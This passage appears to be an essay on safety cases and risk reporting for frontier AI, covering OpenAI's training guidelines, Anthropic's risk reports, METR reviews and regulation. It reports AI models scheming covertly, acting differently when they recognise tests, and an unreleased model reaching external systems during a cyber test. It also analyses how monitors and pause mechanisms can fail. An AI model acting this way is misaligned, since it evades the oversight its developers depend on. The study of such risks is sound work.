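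This record shows a reviewer which decision was meant to reduce which risk, but not whether the remaining risk is small enough. The paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims the developers did not intend. If a company ran an agent a million times a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 runs with scheming each day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent could do in each run and what would stop it.

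Catastrophes also cause a problem when engineers combine probability with severity to estimate risk. The severity of human extinction may seem infinite, which would make the risk infinite too, however small the probability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan suggest addressing this with the ALARP principle, which lets a risk owner stop adding safety measures when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

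But ALARP only helps if the severity is finite. Suppose a safeguard reduces the probability of a disaster that would kill a million people from three in a million to two in a million. The safeguard prevents one death on average, and people can compare that with its cost. If the severity were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. So someone has to assign a finite value to the catastrophe, which is as much a moral decision as a technical one.

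The sketch covers only two of many possible hazardous events, and its evidence comes from published research rather than from one particular model. Its top-level goal also does not allow for the residual risk that the paper elsewhere says someone must accept. The sketch shows how to structure a safety case, but a developer would still have to supply most of the content.

### Why frontier cases start from capabilities

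A model's abilities are a natural place to start looking for possible harms, partly because a general-purpose model has no single intended function to analyse. Another reason is that existing systems could already help with cyberattacks and showed early signs of deception, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

Good decisions in development are also weaker evidence for a neural network than for an engine. An engineer can calculate how much strength a thicker blade adds, but nobody can calculate how removing 10,000 documents from the training text will change a model. Delseny and colleagues had already found it intractable to trace faults in training to accidents. Developers therefore have to test whether their precautions worked. Development records help them choose what to test, which supports using both kinds of evidence.

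Writers on frontier safety cases had given development some attention. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment decisions but said their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl, Sett and colleagues briefly discussed the other stages of a model's life. In *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), Hilton and colleagues at AISI included development steps and asked how much current training methods encourage deception.

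Feakins, Habli and Morgan acknowledge all this but find the discussion too thin. They object to Hilton and colleagues' idea of a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at different stages affect one another. For example, developers who filter weapons research out of the training text may need less protection against dangerous questions later. They also object to the implication that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters more when a model is more capable and opaque.

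Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in a 2025 essay, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan, Greenblatt believes that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is that someone assigned to argue that a model is safe will look for supporting evidence and give too little weight to the rest.

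Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that this describes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. They say a safety case done properly collects evidence about risk throughout development. But their reply is about how people should write safety cases, and Greenblatt is concerned about what happens when people write them under commercial pressure. One way to test this would be to give two teams the same evidence, ask one to argue that the model is safe and the other to estimate the risk, and compare their conclusions.

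### An incident before release

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs models, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

The incident supports the safety engineers' main criticism. OpenAI had not released the model, so a safety case that began at deployment would not have covered the test.

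It also suggests that a company's culture matters for highly capable systems. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by the Straits Times, reports that two employees had warned executives about security months earlier. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

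Safety engineers would have recorded such a warning in a hazard log, which lists each known hazard and can name the person responsible for dealing with it. Executives could still have failed to act, but the log would have shown who decided to go ahead and why.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI says such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, partly because of the unpredictable complexity of each new generation of models.

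*OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the three kinds of protection that the documentation covers.

| Protection | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Check the training data, repair tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
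| Containment | Secure both the sandbox and the computers that run it, keep attacking them to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of what agents do |
| Monitoring | Detect known kinds of misbehaviour, and pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time |

Once the training team has written its case, a member of another team looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

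The senior leaders in charge of a run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to check the case. The company needs a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, it should publish the findings.

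Ifeng's *OpenAI Proposes Safety Guidelines for Frontier AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. Developers may use one model to generate training data for another or to grade its answers, so retiring the first model would not remove its influence on the second.

These guidelines address much of the safety engineers' criticism. They apply before release, describe what should happen when a case stops being valid, and make named people responsible. The dissent report also serves the purpose Clymer and colleagues intended for a risk case, and it partly addresses Greenblatt's concern because someone is paid to argue the other side.

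### Will the new rules stop a dangerous run?

The automatic pause depends on people keeping up with the alerts. Suppose a run produces ten million records a day, ten of which show serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless records would raise about 10,000 false alerts a day. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. The company could mark only some alerts as high priority, but the rule for choosing them might exclude a genuine one. Since every pause is expensive, staff would also be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive.

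Several vetoes may also give less protection than one would expect. The reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they may overlook the same flaw. They also need a criterion for using the veto, and the case has to state what level of risk is acceptable.

A dissent report needs someone who feels free to dissent. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI accused the dismissed researchers of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, a safety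 case that relies on internal dissent should include evidence that staff are willing to disagree.

Another safety employee had resigned shortly before. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports the employee's view that a culture of rapid development makes failures more likely.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes making safety cases the main control on AI development. Under the proposal it criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they aren't convinced. Westover compares this with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. A thief could steal a dangerous model, or the method for building it, before any decision about deployment. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this objection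 because they apply to training and include security.

Westover's other main objection, which also applies to OpenAI's guidelines, is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects this to weaken the rule, although in principle it should make the rule stricter, since a developer without a convincing case would have to stop. Without an agreed standard, auditors would have to rely on judgement, and companies would press them to let development continue. Auditors could then approve a dangerous model on the basis of an inadequate case. Westover would prefer temporary limits that don't depend on a safety case, such as a six-month wait before companies can use a new model for AI research.

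OpenAI stopped training without waiting for a finished safety case. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI paused training for the Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold. Heath wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models as a reason for slowing down. This shows that a company can act on evidence of danger, but OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed.

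### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, the format that Greenblatt's title recommends. These reports too argue for a conclusion. In 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models would act against their developers' wishes and contribute to a catastrophe, which it judged to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

The company also released an internal review and one by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR was more critical of the next report, from February 2026, which argued that models automating research and development posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did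 not adequately support this claim.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a computer security perspective, highlights what had changed in Anthropic's 186-page report. Anthropic raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anyone who relied on those classifiers in a safety case during that time would have been wrong without knowing it, even if the case had been sound on the day of release.

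The report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because Anthropic's best tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about automated research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research.

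*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions differed. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

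A factor of 1.97 is only slightly below two. Work that took two years at the old pace would take 12 months at twice the speed, and about five and a half days longer at 1.97 times the speed. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much larger gap.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Brinsa, most of the team agreed but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Changing an assumption about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence therefore did not support a claim as definite as "Not yet by a factor of 2".

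On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

### When outsiders cannot see the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

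Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up could cause the harm the report is meant to prevent. But the same information is commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more without seeing it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

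Assurance involves a speaker and a listener, and here the listener with the evidence was METR. Everyone else could judge METR's competence and independence but could not follow the argument from evidence to conclusion. According to Brinsa, METR itself relied on documents and conversations with staff, and did not ask to test the unreleased models.

The documents in the SMIRK safety case are public, so anyone can find that one limit in the specification differs from the limit used in the results. Anthropic's public and private reports had a similar mismatch, but finding it required special access.

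The terms of a review also affect how much readers can learn from its publication. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company can suppress reviews, readers can't know whether the published ones are typical. The November terms were better in this respect because METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

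Who requests the review also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Mowshowitz also objects that the report sometimes concedes a criticism without changing its conclusion. A structured safety case would make this easier to spot, because the conceded point would appear as an unanswered challenge to a particular claim.

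Developers can allow some checks without revealing secrets. Tang (2026) observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently can't confirm that the model they use is the one the testers examined, or that a test record is complete. Some operating systems solve a similar problem with hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file is altered. A developer could publish the hash of a redacted document and later show the full text to an auditor. The auditor could then confirm that nobody had changed the document, but couldn't tell from the hash whether it was accurate or included everything relevant.

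### What the law requires

In some industries, the law specifies who must see a safety case. British regulations have required safety cases for offshore energy installations since 1992, and carmakers can derive detailed requirements from ISO 26262. Feakins, Habli and Morgan consider the lack of equivalent standards one of the main obstacles to safety cases for frontier AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is mainly about disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

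The law sensibly tries to generate evidence for later policy, since detailed rules could soon be out of date and waiting for better evidence could leave the public unprotected. How well this works depends on decisions that California still has to make, including how detailed the companies' frameworks must be. The "verify" half of the policy would be weak unless the state strengthened its capacity for independent assessment and made sure it received enough information about serious incidents, as Singer and colleagues also want it to do.

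The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes developers responsible for reducing the risk of harm and requires technical documentation for EU officials to review, according to CIO Dive. Signing the code is voluntary, and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Unlike publication, review by officials lets a company share commercially sensitive evidence without giving it to competitors.

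OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company responds to the Californian and European rules. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. The September guidelines cover training more directly, but they are the company's own and it expects to revise them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage, from sandboxed research through internal use to public release.

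Britain is taking a voluntary route for now. In October 2026, after the prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, the AI Security Institute published a plan, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute warns that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements. Such standards could give developers writing safety cases the agreed requirements they now lack. Until a regulator or a contract makes the standards binding, though, each company can still decide how much of its evidence to show to outsiders.
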